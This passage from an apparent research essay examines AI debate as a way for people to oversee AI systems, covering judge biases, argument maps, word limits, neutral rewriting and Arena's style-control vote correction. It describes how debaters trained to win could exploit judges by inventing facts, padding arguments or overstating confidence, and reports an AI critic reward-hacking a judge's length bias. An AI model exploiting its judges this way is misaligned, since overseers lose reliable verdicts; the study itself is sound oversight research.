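However, the true side always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, so the gap may exist only because the second pair was harder. Votes from the mystery website offer a rough check. The table gives the culprit's share of the guilty votes that readers of the full story cast for the two suspects, alongside the accuracy of the judges who explained their verdicts.

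| Story | True side spoke | Readers' votes for the culprit | Judges who were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing quarterback | first | 84% | 72% |
| Diamond necklace | first | 53% | 66% |
| Missing briefcase | second | 58% | 29% |
| Stolen trophy | second | 86% | 51% |

The two pairs were about equally hard for readers, but the judges did much worse on the pair in which the true side spoke second. This suggests that speaking first is an advantage. A judge who knows nothing about the case first learns about it from the opening speaker, and may interpret later speeches to fit that account. But two stories of each kind are too few to settle the matter, and a story that is easy to solve when read in full can become hard when two debaters summarise it.

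If the first speaker's advantage is real, it affects the judge's choice in these debates more than the correct answer does. Liu and colleagues estimate a lean of 0.45 towards the first speaker and a pull of 0.37 from the rhetoric, in the choice model's units. Their counts imply a pull of about 0.08 from the correct answer on the same scale, with an interval that includes zero.

Speaking order and rhetoric may also interact. Judges sided with the first speaker 71% of the time in plain debates, 67% when the first speaker used rhetoric, and 50% when the second speaker did. Rhetoric did not visibly help the first speaker, who already had an advantage, but it cancelled that advantage when the second speaker used it. This difference is only just larger than chance would usually produce.

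AI judges may instead favour the second speaker, as one did in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), where the second debater could read the first one's latest argument before replying. A correction for speaking order developed on AI judges could therefore make people's judgments worse.

Showing half the judges each debate in reverse order, as in the experiment on unfamiliar science, cancels out order bias across many verdicts, but it can't correct that bias for one person reading a single debate.

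### Does noticing the rhetoric help?

After the verdict, Liu and colleagues asked the judges whether they had noticed biased debating behaviour. In the altered debates, 55% said they had, compared with 49% in the plain debates, which contained no planted rhetoric. Treating these shares as hit and false-alarm rates gives a d' of about 0.17, which is hard to distinguish from zero. Only 30% of judges in the altered debates could say which side had used the rhetoric, and 11% could name its kind.

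Judges who identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, while the others chose it 63% of the time. This is weak evidence that a warning about rhetoric would protect people, because judges were asked to identify that side only after giving their verdict, and someone who has just rejected a side is likely to call it biased. The gap could therefore appear even if no judge had noticed the manipulation.

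Even if noticing the rhetoric made judges discount it, noticing it didn't make them better at finding the culprit. Of those who identified the manipulated side, 52.3% were right, compared with 51.2% of the rest. This is because the manipulated side was right half the time, so a judge who always spotted the rhetoric and voted against it would have scored 50%.

Discounting rhetoric helps a judge only if the wrong side uses more of it. If 70% of the debaters who rely on jargon are defending falsehoods, voting against them is right 70% of the time. The wrong side may use more rhetoric when a dishonest speaker faces an honest one who refuses to use it. This is less likely when one AI model argues both sides after training that rewarded it for winning, since it would have learned the same habits for true and false answers. A judge who distrusts jargon would also reject a traffic engineer's sound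 argument if it needed technical terms.

Experience did not reliably protect judges either. People who said they were familiar with the kind of rhetoric in their debate followed it just as often as people who weren't (odds ratio 1.00, interval 0.87 to 1.14). Judges familiar with detective stories were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those with little familiarity. Fewer than half of the judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right, unlike the confident judges in the debates about unfamiliar science.

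### Judges who cited physical evidence

About two thirds of the judges explained their choice in writing, and two researchers sorted the explanations by the main reason given. Judges who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time (43 of 56), compared with 46% (86 of 186) for those who relied on anything else, such as opportunity or suspicious behaviour. Liu and colleagues suggest that directing judges' attention to certain kinds of evidence might help them, but note that they haven't tested this.

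The pattern comes almost entirely from the necklace story, where judges who cited physical evidence were right in 29 of 34 cases and the others in 4 of 16. In the quarterback story, judges who cited physical evidence did worse, with 63% accuracy compared with 76% for those who didn't. The briefcase and trophy stories, which had the lowest accuracy, supplied only three of the 56 explanations.

Even in the necklace story, judges may have chosen a culprit first and explained the choice afterwards. The main physical clue, the heel marks, points to Fiona. Judges who had chosen her would naturally mention the marks, and so count as relying on physical evidence. Those who had chosen the colonel would mention his large pockets, and many explanations of that sort were classed as opportunity. The correlation would then appear even if attending to physical evidence helped nobody.

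Telling a judge to look for physical evidence would also work only where that evidence supports the correct answer. It would have helped with the necklace, as a hint would. On a question about a bus lane or a medical treatment, a judge needs to recognize which evidence bears on the conclusion, a skill she lacks.

Judges who cited physical evidence were no less swayed by the rhetoric. In altered debates, they chose the manipulated side 69% of the time, compared with 62% for all judges who gave reasons. Only the eight judges who based their verdict on an inconsistency in the case seemed to resist, and two of them still chose the manipulated side. Eight people are too few to support a debiasing technique, though checking for contradictions at least bears directly on whether an argument is sound.

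### Checklists and scoring criteria

Liu and colleagues propose that judges work through explicit criteria before deciding. A judge would assess how well the evidence supports each side, whether the reasoning is valid, and how each side responded to counterarguments. They take the idea partly from competitive debating, where judges fill in score sheets, and partly from research on courts.

Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2007) argue in *Blinking on the Bench* that judges in court usually begin with an intuitive answer and only sometimes correct it by deliberating. They gave 252 Florida trial judges three short problems with tempting wrong answers. One asks for the price of a ball if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The answer is five cents, but ten comes to mind first. The judges solved 1.23 problems on average, about as many as students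 at selective universities, and nearly a third solved none. In another experiment, an absurd settlement demand of $10 million affected the damages that judges awarded, though it should have been irrelevant.

These results are good evidence that training and professional experience don't remove the problem. A decade later, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017) reviewed experiments and court data in *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers* and concluded that judges still rely heavily on intuition.

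The evidence for the remedy is much weaker. Liu and colleagues write that such measures have reduced the variation between judges' decisions, and they cite the 2007 article. But where Guthrie and colleagues recommend checklists, they report no trial of them on judges. They rely on an analogy with medicine, where a computerised reminder system lowered the share of unsafe diagnostic workups from 45.2% to 32.7%. That system helped doctors who had overlooked something, but a judge can consider every item on a list and still find the jargon impressive. Less variation also wouldn't prove better judgement, since judges could all fall for the same fallacy.

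Guthrie and colleagues acknowledge that lists of factors have drawbacks. Items may overlap, so that one consideration counts twice, and weighing them against each other may itself take intuition. Judges also base decisions on two or three factors and pay little attention to the others. Guthrie and colleagues discuss a related measure, requiring judges to give reasons, but describe the psychological findings on it as mixed. In one experiment, people who had to give reasons became better at estimating the length of the Amazon but worse at predicting which advertisements others would like. Guthrie and colleagues suspect that most legal decisions are more like the first task. Finding the flaw in an argument is probably also more like estimating a length than predicting other people's tastes.

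The detective experiment gives a reason to doubt score sheets, although the evidence comes only from an AI judge. Before any person saw a debate, an AI model scored both sides on a sheet adapted from school debating, with up to five points each for clarity, organisation, evidence, argumentation, responsiveness and conduct. Both sides needed at least 27 points out of 30, labelled "excellent", and Liu and colleagues regenerated any debate that fell short. All 16 debates with deliberate fallacies therefore met a standard that explicitly included logic. Half of the points were for clarity, organisation and conduct, and a fallacious argument can earn all of these. Scoring evidence could even increase the bias towards verbosity, by rewarding the side that lists more reasons.

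A checklist for human judges would have to focus on the link between evidence and conclusion, and would need testing. The 68 debates are public, so a researcher could give the checklist to one group of judges and not to another. Each group would need about 500 judges of altered debates to give an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a checklist that removed the whole 8.6-point shift. The researcher would also have to count correct verdicts, because their share could stay at 51.5% even if the shift disappeared.

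## Argument maps

An argument map is a diagram with a box for each claim and lines showing which claims support or oppose others. When reading prose, people often fail to notice that a claim doesn't support its conclusion. Davies (2012) describes a study in which college students read, for example, that people should be allowed only two children because children are small. The students distinguished acceptable arguments from flawed ones and from bare assertions with only 66% accuracy.

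A judge could take a course in argument mapping to help her read ordinary prose more carefully, or she could receive a finished map along with the arguments. Most of the evidence concerns courses lasting two or three months, but a person judging AI arguments would usually get a finished map.

### How to draw one

The mapper first finds the conclusion, the claim that everything else in the text supports, and puts it at the top. Words such as "therefore" and "since" help identify it in many but not all texts. Twardy's *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking* describes a homework exercise on a two-sentence letter to a newspaper. The letter was a reply to an academic who thought that Shakespeare was Italian because almost half of his plays are set in Italy. The writer asked whether Isaac Asimov, who set almost all his novels in outer space, was a Martian. The students couldn't agree even on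 the conclusion, which the letter never states.

The premises come next, each written as a full sentence in its own box. The mapper has to decide which of them support the conclusion only in combination. "Socrates is human" supports "Socrates is mortal" only if all humans are mortal, so those two premises form a single reason and share one line to the conclusion. A premise that would still support the conclusion if the others were false gets its own line.

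The most common mistake among Twardy's students was confusing premises that are needed together with separate reasons, which can make a weak argument look strong. Suppose an argument needs three premises, each with an independent 80% chance of being true. The chance that all three are true is 0.8³, or 51%. If the mapper draws them as three separate reasons, each enough to establish the conclusion, the chance that at least one is true is 1 − 0.2³, or 99%.

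The mapper then adds any premises the author left unstated. Twardy taught two checks for finding them, both devised by Neil Thomason. Every meaningful term in the conclusion must appear in each reason for it, and every meaningful term in a premise must appear again in a neighbouring premise or in the conclusion. A term that fails either check indicates a missing premise. The new premise must be worded carefully. When students mapped an argument about cognitive bias, they often wrote that people see what they expect, which Twardy calls a description of delusion. The author meant something closer to people interpreting ambiguous evidence in favour of their own position.

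Finally, the mapper attaches each objection or reply to the claim it attacks. In the software used for teaching in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018), a green bracket labelled "because" holds a reason, a red bracket labelled "however" holds an objection, and a dashed border marks an unstated premise.

Argument mapping is slow. Twardy estimates that carefully mapping a two-paragraph argument takes at least half an hour, and he spent more than an hour on an argument by the philosopher David Hume that he thought he already understood.

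### The bus lane on a map

The two arguments about the bus lane fit on one map. Square brackets mark premises that neither debater stated.

- The bus lane made the street safer.
  - Because accidents there fell from 40 to 30 the year after the town painted it, and [without the lane there would have been about 40 again].
    - However, accidents fell by a quarter that year on every large street in town, with or without a bus lane, and [this street would have followed the others].
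      - Because higher fuel prices reduced traffic.

The map reduces the four hundred words in favour of the lane to one stated premise. Exposure-adjusted incidence and lane discipline get no boxes because the argument doesn't depend on them. The stated premise is only a comparison of two years, while the conclusion is that the lane caused the change, so the mapper has to add the bracketed claim about what would have happened without the lane. Once that claim has a box, the councillor can see that nothing supports it and that the other debater's evidence is directly relevant to it, since a fall of a quarter would have taken 40 accidents down to 30 anyway.

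The fuel prices support the assumption that this street would have followed the others, since its drivers pay the same prices. They only explain why accidents fell across the town, though a hasty mapper could easily enter them as evidence that accidents fell. Twardy saw third-year students make this mistake repeatedly, entering a theory as a reason to believe the experimental results that were supposed to support it.

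Suppose the second debater invented the figures for the other streets. The map would be the same, because a false premise has the same box and line as a true one. The councillor would reject a lane that may have prevented ten accidents a year. The map shows her which figures to check, but if she can't check them, it protects her no better than the prose did.

An argument map can also fail to show that a word has changed meaning. In Twardy's example, a crust of bread is better than a juicy steak, because the crust is better than nothing and nothing is better than the steak. Every term appears more than once and the argument passes both of Thomason's checks, even though "nothing" changes meaning. In the bus lane debate, "safer" could mean fewer accidents or less risk on each journey, and less traffic can reduce accidents without making each journey less risky.

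### What students gain from a mapping course

The best-known results come from the University of Melbourne, where students in a 12-week course practised argument mapping on a computer. Before and after the course, they took the California Critical Thinking Skills Test, which has 34 multiple-choice questions. Van Gelder (2015) reports in *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* that their scores rose by about 0.87 standard deviations, or roughly four more right answers. Van Gelder developed the method, and his study had no control group. He compares this gain with averages from other research, which are about 0.11 standard deviations for a semester at university without special training and 0.34 for college teaching of critical thinking in general.

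To test whether the gains depended on the enthusiasm of the method's inventor, van Gelder, Melbourne put Twardy in charge of the lectures. Twardy was an inexperienced teacher from Monash University who had doubted the method. His class gained 0.72 standard deviations, although he thought he had taught the first half badly. This makes van Gelder's enthusiasm a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because van Gelder still taught two of the nine tutorial groups. Twardy writes that the two studies had no explicit control groups, only comparisons with classes that differed in teacher, material, size and motivation, though Davies describes both as having control groups.

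*Improving critical thinking using web based argument mapping exercises with automated feedback* (Butchart, Forster and colleagues, 2009) describes a study at Monash in which the teaching method of one course changed from semester to semester. Students whose mapping software told them at once whether each step was right gained 0.45 standard deviations, or two questions. Students in the standard course gained 0.19, and those who mapped without automated feedback gained 0.22. The difference between 0.45 and 0.19 has a rough 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.61, and Butchart and colleagues say that no statistically reliable conclusion follows from it. Students gained almost as much, 0.40, without any maps when lecturers stopped to ask a multiple-choice question and let them argue about the answer with a neighbour.

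Only a few studies compare mapping with another way of showing the same structure. *The promotion of critical thinking skills through argument mapping* (Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart, 2011) compared a mapping course, a course in writing hierarchical outlines, and a control group, using 81 psychology students. After eight weeks, both the mappers and the outliners scored higher than the control group on inductive reasoning. The mappers also scored higher than the control group on evaluation, and the outliners on analysis. The mappers and the outliners did not differ significantly. With about 27 students in each group, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least three quarters of a standard deviation, so mapping could still be noticeably better or worse than outlining. The same researchers' next trial, *An evaluation of argument mapping as a method of enhancing critical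 thinking* (2012), compared an online mapping course with no instruction, so it can't separate the effect of the maps from that of the lessons.

Davies also reports two studies by Mara Harrell at Carnegie Mellon University. In the first, students who learned diagramming did better than those who didn't. In the second, which corrected some weaknesses of the first, students who learned diagramming gained an average of 0.22 on her scale, against 0.18 for the others, but the difference wasn't significant. Students with the lowest initial scores gained most. Davies takes this as a sign that mapping helps weaker students, but some low scorers had probably done unusually badly on the first test and would have improved anyway.

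The Princeton seminar that Cullen and colleagues studied was far more demanding. For 12 weeks, first-year students spent at least ten hours a week mapping passages from philosophy papers, and they received written feedback on their maps. The researchers tested 105 of them and 56 other first-year students on logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). From beginning to end, the seminar students improved by 2.6 questions and the others by 0.5. The seminar group had started slightly lower, and adjusting for this reduced its advantage to 1.5 questions (95% interval 0.7 to 2.3).

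Cullen and colleagues could not assign students at random, but they looked for control students who had wanted a place in the seminar. The control students took ordinary Princeton courses with no training in argument analysis. The researchers therefore say they can't tell how much of the improvement came from the diagrams and how much from months of supervised work on arguments.

| Course | Gain (standard deviations) | Compared with |
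|---|---|---|
| Melbourne, van Gelder | 0.87 | averages from other studies |
| Melbourne, Twardy | 0.72 | other classes |
| Monash, with automated feedback | 0.45 | standard course in another semester, 0.19 |
| Monash, without automated feedback | 0.22 | the same standard course, 0.19 |
| Princeton, Cullen and colleagues | 0.77 | students without the seminar, 0.11 |

The Princeton gain is more impressive because it was measured on LSAT questions. In studies where students took both tests, according to Cullen and colleagues, gains on the LSAT questions were only a third as large as on the Californian test. They also criticise the Californian test for its low reliability and for having two versions that are not equally difficult. Everyone at Monash took the same version first, so the absolute gains there may be slightly inaccurate, but the comparison between methods should still be valid.

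These gains are unlikely to reflect scepticism rather than better discrimination, because each question has a single right option and a student can't improve her score merely by distrusting everything. But in a test, nobody is trying to persuade the reader. In Twardy's paraphrase of a typical question, Susan and Andrew eat out whenever Mark is late for dinner, and the student has to work out what must follow. A student who has learned to answer such questions may still trust the longer or more confident of two AI debaters.

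### The dispute over practice

Van Gelder attributes the weaker results to a lack of practice. He writes that his method consists of lots of practice using argument mapping software, but that other teachers who try it tend to keep the software and leave out most of the practice. He predicts that their students will gain less, and complains that these studies provide little evidence about the method.

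The Monash students did practise less, mapping for five to seven hours over the semester against an average of ten at Melbourne. Melbourne students who practised more also gained more, with a correlation of 0.31. Practice time therefore accounts for about a tenth of the variation in their gains, and part of the correlation may exist because keen students both practise more and learn more.

Davies summarises a thesis by Claudia María Álvarez Ortiz, who pooled 52 studies. Critical thinking courses in philosophy departments produced an average gain of 0.34 standard deviations without argument mapping, 0.51 with some, and 0.78 with a lot. In Van Gelder's collection of 26 before-and-after studies, the gain was about 0.7 overall and 0.85 for the 15 most intensive courses.

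However, he counts a course as intensive only if its instructors are also highly skilled at mapping, so the comparison can't separate the effect of practice from that of good teaching. Butchart and colleagues add that the Melbourne students worked in pairs and used different software. The Melbourne program let students write claims in their own words and move the boxes around, while the Monash program made them select pieces of a given text and place each claim before adding the premises under it. The software can't be the whole explanation, because the Monash students who gained only 0.22 were using the Melbourne program.

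Even if van Gelder is right about practice, the maps themselves may not matter. Students who spent the same hours taking arguments apart in prose, with equally good feedback, might gain as much. Twardy suspects they wouldn't, because prose lets a student avoid deciding how the premises fit together, but he admits he could be wrong. Van Gelder wrote in 2015 that nobody had run a large randomised trial comparing a mapping course with a similar course without maps. Rider and Thomason (2008), who also recommend intensive mapping, called for proper experiments. Such a trial would have to fix the hours of practice in advance, or advocates of mapping could blame a disappointing result on too little practice.

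In *The effectiveness of a single intervention of computer-aided argument mapping*, Carrington, Chen and colleagues (2011) gave accounting and marketing students one 50-minute session with an expert. The students then used argument maps in their ordinary coursework. Of those who answered a questionnaire, 68% in one subject and 59% in the other agreed that mapping was effective. Only 25 of the 182 marketing students took a critical thinking test both before and after. Their scores rose, but they were volunteers and the study had no comparison group.

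An organisation that employs people to judge AI debates every day could train them with a Princeton-style course. A councillor with only a few days to make a single decision would not have time for the course and would have to rely on a map drawn by someone else.

### Reading a finished map

Experiments on finished maps have mostly tested memory. In *An examination of the effects of argument mapping on students' memory*, Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2013) gave 131 students ten minutes to study 30 claims for and against the idea that computers can think. Some read the claims as text and others as a map. The students then had to recall, without the material, the reasons and objections that belonged to particular claims. In a lecture hall, map readers scored 8.0 out of 28 on average and text readers 5.8. Students who worked alone in a booth scored lower, but the map raised their scores by about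 as much.

The students then took a comprehension test, in which they judged whether each of 12 statements supported or opposed the central claim. Guessing would have earned 6 points. Averaged over both settings, text readers scored 7.2 and map readers 6.6. The difference wasn't significant, and its rough 95% interval runs from 1.5 points worse with a map to 0.2 points better, so a substantial benefit is unlikely under these conditions. An earlier experiment by the same researchers also found better memory and no gain in comprehension.

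The conditions were unfavourable to the map in some ways. The students had attended only one lecture on mapping. They knew a test was coming, so they may have memorised claims without thinking about how they were connected. They also had to answer from memory, whereas a judge could consult the map while deciding.

In a second experiment, 286 students studied a map or a text about whether aggression has biological causes. When tested immediately afterwards, map readers recalled more than text readers if the material had 30 claims (10.8 points out of 24, against 7.8). The gap was smaller with 50 claims (6.5 against 5.3), though the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance. A week later, map and text readers did not differ significantly at either length.

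A judge who decides on the spot might not need to remember the argument a week later. Better immediate recall could help her notice that a debater's third speech contradicts the first, but it would also help her remember a false premise.

In the third experiment, students read a text and then filled in 12 empty boxes on a partly finished map, filled in 12 empty lines in an outline, or wrote a summary. The mappers scored 9.4 out of 24 on recall, the outliners 7.8 and the summarisers 4.8. The difference between map and outline wasn't significant, and Dwyer and colleagues suggest that organising the claims in a hierarchy may matter more than arranging them in space. If so, an indented list like the one for the bus lane might help a judge about as much as coloured boxes.

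Students did not evaluate arguments in any of these experiments. Cullen and colleagues announced a series in which the task is closer to a judge's. Beginners learn argument analysis from either diagrams or prose, and then answer questions about the structure of short texts. While they answer, one group can look at a diagram of the argument and the other at a matching description in words. Comparing the groups would show whether a diagram helps more than the same analysis in words. The questions still don't test whether students can tell if an argument is sound, since someone can identify every premise correctly without knowing which are true.

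In *Reasoning on conflicting information* (2022), young adults drew lines to show which arguments attacked which, then judged whether each argument was acceptable. The study compared these judgements with the predictions of a formal theory of argumentation. Agreement would mean that people can follow a pattern of attacks and replies, which is useful to a judge, but the theory works from that pattern and does not check the facts.

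Software has presented its own arguments to people as diagrams since at least 2009. *Knowledge-driven enhancements for task composition in bioinformatics* (2009) reports an evaluation of one such system, in which nine users preferred a graph of an argument and eight preferred a written version. These preferences don't show which format helped users judge correctly. More than half of the biologists in the study overrode the system's results using what they knew about the data, which people judging AI arguments on an unfamiliar subject can't do.

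A direct test with AI debaters would need sound arguments, arguments with a missing link, and arguments with a false premise. Some judges would see each argument as text, others as an outline, and others as a map. Suppose that judges who read text accept 70% of the sound arguments and 60% of both unsound kinds. If a map lowered acceptance of arguments with a missing link to 40% and changed nothing else, discrimination (d') would rise from 0.27 to 0.78 for those arguments but stay at 0.27 for arguments with a false premise. An AI system trained to persuade judges who read maps would then do better by inventing facts than by skipping steps. If acceptance of sound arguments also fell, part of the apparent benefit would come from judges becoming more sceptical in general.

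### Boxes, colours and who draws the map

Maps remove many of the surface cues in prose but can add others, most obviously size. The debater in favour of the bus lane could add boxes saying that lanes keep buses away from cyclists, that painted roads make drivers slow down, and that other towns have built similar lanes. Each claim might be true, but the argument would still lack evidence about what would have happened on this street without the lane. A councillor who compared five boxes with two might feel that the side with five had the stronger case. Dwyer and colleagues varied the size of their maps from 30 to 50 claims, but they measured the effect on recall, not on agreement.

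A map can also look more rigorous than the argument in it. The program used at Melbourne shows strong reasons in bright green and weak ones in a paler shade, and the one Cullen and colleagues used can draw thicker lines for stronger evidence. The person making the map chooses these settings, so if an AI debater made its own map, a thick line or bright shade would show only how confident the debater wanted to appear, much as a confident tone does in prose. The map-reading experiments did not test whether such features affect verdicts. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of judges the same argument with different line widths, or with and without a few irrelevant boxes.

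It therefore matters who draws the map. A debater that draws its own can present premises as separate reasons when they only work together, which made a 51% chance look like 99% in the earlier calculation. It can also attribute to its opponent an unstated premise that is far too strong and then attack it, as Twardy's students unintentionally did to the author who wrote on cognitive bias.

A separate AI system with no stake in the debate would have no reason to distort the map, but it could still make mistakes. Cullen and colleagues list the mistakes their students commonly made: confusing a premise with the evidence for it, splitting premises that belong together or joining ones that don't, adding unnecessary premises, and leaving out important assumptions. Instructors caught these errors by comparing each map with the text. A judge could do the same, but would lose much of the time the map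 was meant to save. Without that comparison, the judge would have no warning of errors, because a wrong map can look as tidy as a correct one.

The debaters could do some of this checking, since each has a reason to point out errors that favour the other side. Both would see the map before the judge did, and either could object to a particular box or line. The judge would then need to settle only that point, as in debates that narrow to a single disputed claim. This would help most with errors in structure, which she can check against the text in front of her. If the debaters disagreed about whether accidents on the other streets really fell, she would still have to choose between two assertions.

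## Equal length and neutral style

An argument map removes the debaters' prose. A milder remedy keeps the prose but makes the two arguments similar in length and style, so that a judge can't favour one for being longer or sounding more confident. An organiser can limit the length of both arguments beforehand, have a third system rewrite them in one neutral style, or leave the texts unchanged and correct the votes statistically afterwards.

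### What people reward in AI text

Presentation can hide errors from people rating single AI answers. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models write answers that varied in assertiveness and asked people to mark the mistakes. Assertiveness distorted the number of factual errors people reported, making confident answers look more accurate than they were. A judge who tries to ignore tone and look only for errors may therefore still be misled, because tone affects which errors she finds.

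In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and AI models compare answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Some of the raters were AI models, so the result doesn't describe people alone, but it fits the detective debates, where the more verbose side gained an estimated 11 points, though that gain could be due to chance.

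It can be reasonable to prefer longer or better formatted text. A numbered list can make a recipe easier to follow, and a longer answer may contain something useful that a shorter one leaves out. But when the councillor decides about the bus lane, a numbered list doesn't make it more likely that the lane prevented accidents.

### Word limits

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, each debater could write at most 150 words a turn for three rounds. A consultant, who had no opponent, could write 300, so the judge read up to 900 words in either format. Khan and colleagues wanted to give judges the same amount of information in both formats and to limit their AI judges' bias towards longer text. Human judges answered 88% of questions correctly in debate and 78% in consultancy, a difference that is hard to attribute to having more to read, since the totals were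 equal. However, each debater had only half as many words to make its case as a consultant did.

Length limits matter more when developers train the debaters. In preliminary runs with an AI judge for *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a critic without a word limit wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every time by exploiting the judge's bias towards length. The researchers therefore limited the length of critiques and rebuttals and penalised debaters in proportion to how far they exceeded the limit.

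Two texts under the same word limit can still differ in length. Under a limit of 150 words, the debater in favour of the bus lane would have to cut its 400 words by more than half, but it could still write 60 more than its opponent, who needed only 90. To close the gap, the opponent would have to pad its argument, which would give the judge new things to be impressed by. If the organiser instead cut the longer text to the length of the shorter one, a debater with a simple falsehood could write twenty words and leave its opponent no room to answer. It is safer to set the limit in advance and accept some difference in length below it.

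Any word limit may also favour falsehoods that are simpler than the truth. "Accidents fell from 40 to 30, so the lane worked" takes ten words. The correct answer might need eight steps of about 30 words each, perhaps because the police also changed how they record accidents halfway through the year. Only five steps fit into a 150-word turn, so the honest debater must either leave out three or shorten all eight to fewer than 20 words each, and statements that short easily become ambiguous.

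One reply is that the debater has several turns and doesn't need to prove all eight steps. It can state its conclusion, wait for its opponent to attack a step, and use its remaining words to defend that step. Irving and colleagues expected good debaters to narrow the dispute this way. This works if the opponent accepts the steps it can't refute, but an opponent trying to use up the honest debater's space can dispute every step.

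The organiser could also give both sides more room whenever either asks for it. But if a false claim takes 20 words to make and 60 to refute, an extra 150 words each would let one side add seven false claims and the other refute two, leaving more falsehoods unanswered than before. Limiting claims instead of words would avoid this, though somebody would have to decide what counts as one claim.

If true answers usually take more words, requiring equal length also removes a useful clue, as in the earlier example where it lowered accuracy from 69% to 61%. The loss is smaller with AI systems trained to win, because they write both true and false answers at whatever length wins.

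### Rewriting both arguments

Word limits leave vocabulary and tone untouched, and a debater can fit a good deal of jargon into 150 words. Under style normalization, a third system with no stake in the result takes both finished arguments, lists the premises and conclusion of each, and writes them out again in the same plain sentences. The two bus lane arguments might become:

- Accidents on this street fell from 40 to 30 in the year after the town painted the lane. The lane therefore made the street safer.
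- Accidents fell by a quarter on every large street in town that year, with or without a bus lane. Higher fuel prices had reduced traffic. The lane therefore did not make this street safer.

The text that was originally 400 words long is now the shorter one, at 25 words to the other's 34. An organiser who also wanted equal length would have to pad the shorter text, which has less content.

Before the judge sees the new versions, a different system or a person has to compare them with the originals. The checker looks in each new version for every premise and qualification from the original, then for anything the debater never wrote. Qualifications are easy to lose. If the second debater had written "on every large street for which the town keeps figures", a rewriter might drop the last six words to make the sentence plainer, and the first debater could then refute a claim the second debater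 never made.

Small error rates add up over a debate. Suppose each argument has eight premises and qualifications, and the rewriter gets each one right 98% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that both rewritten arguments contain no errors is 0.98¹⁶, or 72%. If the checker catches nine errors out of ten, this rises to 0.998¹⁶, or 97%. So the check matters at least as much as the quality of the rewriter. The checker also needs to be independent of the rewriter, since a system that misread a sentence once may well misread it again.

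Rewriting errors tend to favor the unsound argument. A sound argument depends on all its necessary premises, so omitting one can ruin it, while an unsound argument has little to lose. Additions can make an unsound argument look complete. For example, a fluent rewriter may notice that the argument for the bus lane assumes there would have been 40 accidents without it, and write that assumption in as though the debater had established it.

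A rewriter that damages sound arguments or repairs unsound ones makes the two harder to tell apart. Suppose that before rewriting, judges accept 70% of sound arguments and 50% of unsound ones, which gives a d' of 0.52. The rewriter damages one sound argument in ten and repairs one unsound argument in five, and judges treat the damaged ones as they would unsound arguments and the repaired ones as they would sound ones. They now accept 68% of the sound arguments and 54% of the unsound ones, and d' falls to 0.37. Plain language would have to improve their discrimination by more than this loss for the rewriting to help.

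Repairing an argument may not always do harm. A judge who only wants the right answer may benefit if the rewriter supplies a good reason that the debater expressed badly. But if a developer uses her verdict to train the debater, the debater is rewarded for an argument it never made and learns to leave gaps for the rewriter to fill.

An organiser can measure the problem in advance by planting known flaws in a set of arguments, having the system rewrite them, and counting how many flaws remain. The debaters could also object to a rewritten sentence, and the judge would then see the original wording of just that sentence. This would bring back surface cues in a few places, but the judge would not have to rely completely on the rewriter.

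A good rule for neutral style would keep any hedge that belongs to a particular premise and delete general expressions of confidence, such as "there can be no doubt". A hedge on a premise is part of the argument, because "Fuel prices probably reduced traffic" claims less than the same sentence without "probably". Assertive text looks more accurate than it is, so a debater who hedges honestly is at a disadvantage against one who doesn't. Deleting all the hedges would remove this disadvantage, but it would make the honest debater overstate its case.

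The rewriter could also ask the debaters for a probability for each premise and print it beside the premise, in the same form for both sides. This would help the judge only if the debaters reported their probabilities honestly, and a debater rewarded for winning would presumably put 99% beside everything. To discourage this, the organiser could check some premises later and penalise the debater by the squared difference between its probability and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. If the debater's premises are true 70% of the time, the average penalty per premise is 0.29 for claiming 99% and 0.21 for claiming 70%. Whether a difference of 0.08 is enough depends on the size of the reward for winning, and the scheme works only for premises that somebody can eventually check.

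A neutral style doesn't remove the influence of the rewriter's own opinion. If the rewriter favors one side, it may unintentionally explain that side a little more clearly, and the judge would then be following the rewriter's opinion. One way to check for this is to have the same system rewrite arguments for answers it judges correct and for answers it doesn't, then ask readers who know nothing about the subject which texts are clearer.

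### Correcting the votes afterwards

If the effect of presentation can be subtracted from the result, the texts don't need editing. The best-known correction of this kind is used by Arena, a website that ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models respond, and she votes for the response she prefers. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the names appear only after the vote, and votes cast with the names showing don't affect the ranking. The site started as a student research project at Berkeley called Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and has been called Arena since January 2026. Arena reports more than 5 million users a month.

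The ordinary ranking uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every AI model a strength β and chooses these strengths so that the difference between two of them predicts how often one beats the other. In August 2024 the research group then in charge of the site added terms for length and formatting, a method known as style control. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) gives the details. In the notation of the choice model with soundness and a cue, the formula is

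logit P(A beats B) = βA − βB + γ1·Z1 + γ2·Z2 + …

Z = normalized value of (xA − xB) / (xA + xB)

Here x is the length of a response, or the number of headings, bold passages or list items in it. Each γ measures how strongly voters respond to its feature. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative, so a gap of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) is only 0.02 on this scale for responses of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for responses of 20 and 40 tokens.

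Suppose 100 people read the original bus lane texts and 58 vote for the long one, which has 400 words and ten bullet points. The short one has 90 words and no bullet points. The relative difference in length is 310/490, or 0.63, and in bullet points it is 1, the largest possible. If normalizing means dividing by the standard deviation, and this is 0.3 for length and 0.5 for bullet points, then Z is 2.1 for length and 2 for bullet points.

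LMSYS estimated a γ of 0.249 for length and 0.031 for list items. With these values, presentation adds 0.249 × 2.1 + 0.031 × 2 = 0.59 to the long text's logit. The long text's 58% share of the vote corresponds to a logit of 0.32. Subtracting 0.59 leaves −0.26 (calculated before rounding), which lowers its share to 43%.

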